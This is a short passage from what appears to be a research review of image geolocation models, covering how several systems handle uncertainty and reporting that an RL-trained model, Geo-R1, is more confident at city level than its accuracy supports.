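Other systems handle uncertainty while they answer. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) lowers the confidence of a candidate location when the clues conflict, then uses tools to check it. *GeoToken* (2025) predicts a location in steps through a geographic hierarchy and can follow several paths when the prediction is uncertain.

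Reinforcement learning without a calibration reward may make geolocation models more confident. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) tested a trained model, Geo-R1, on IMAGEO-Bench and reports that it was generally more confident in its answers. In one set of results, it got the country right for 81.5% of photos but the city for only 32.7%, so high confidence would be justified only for the country.
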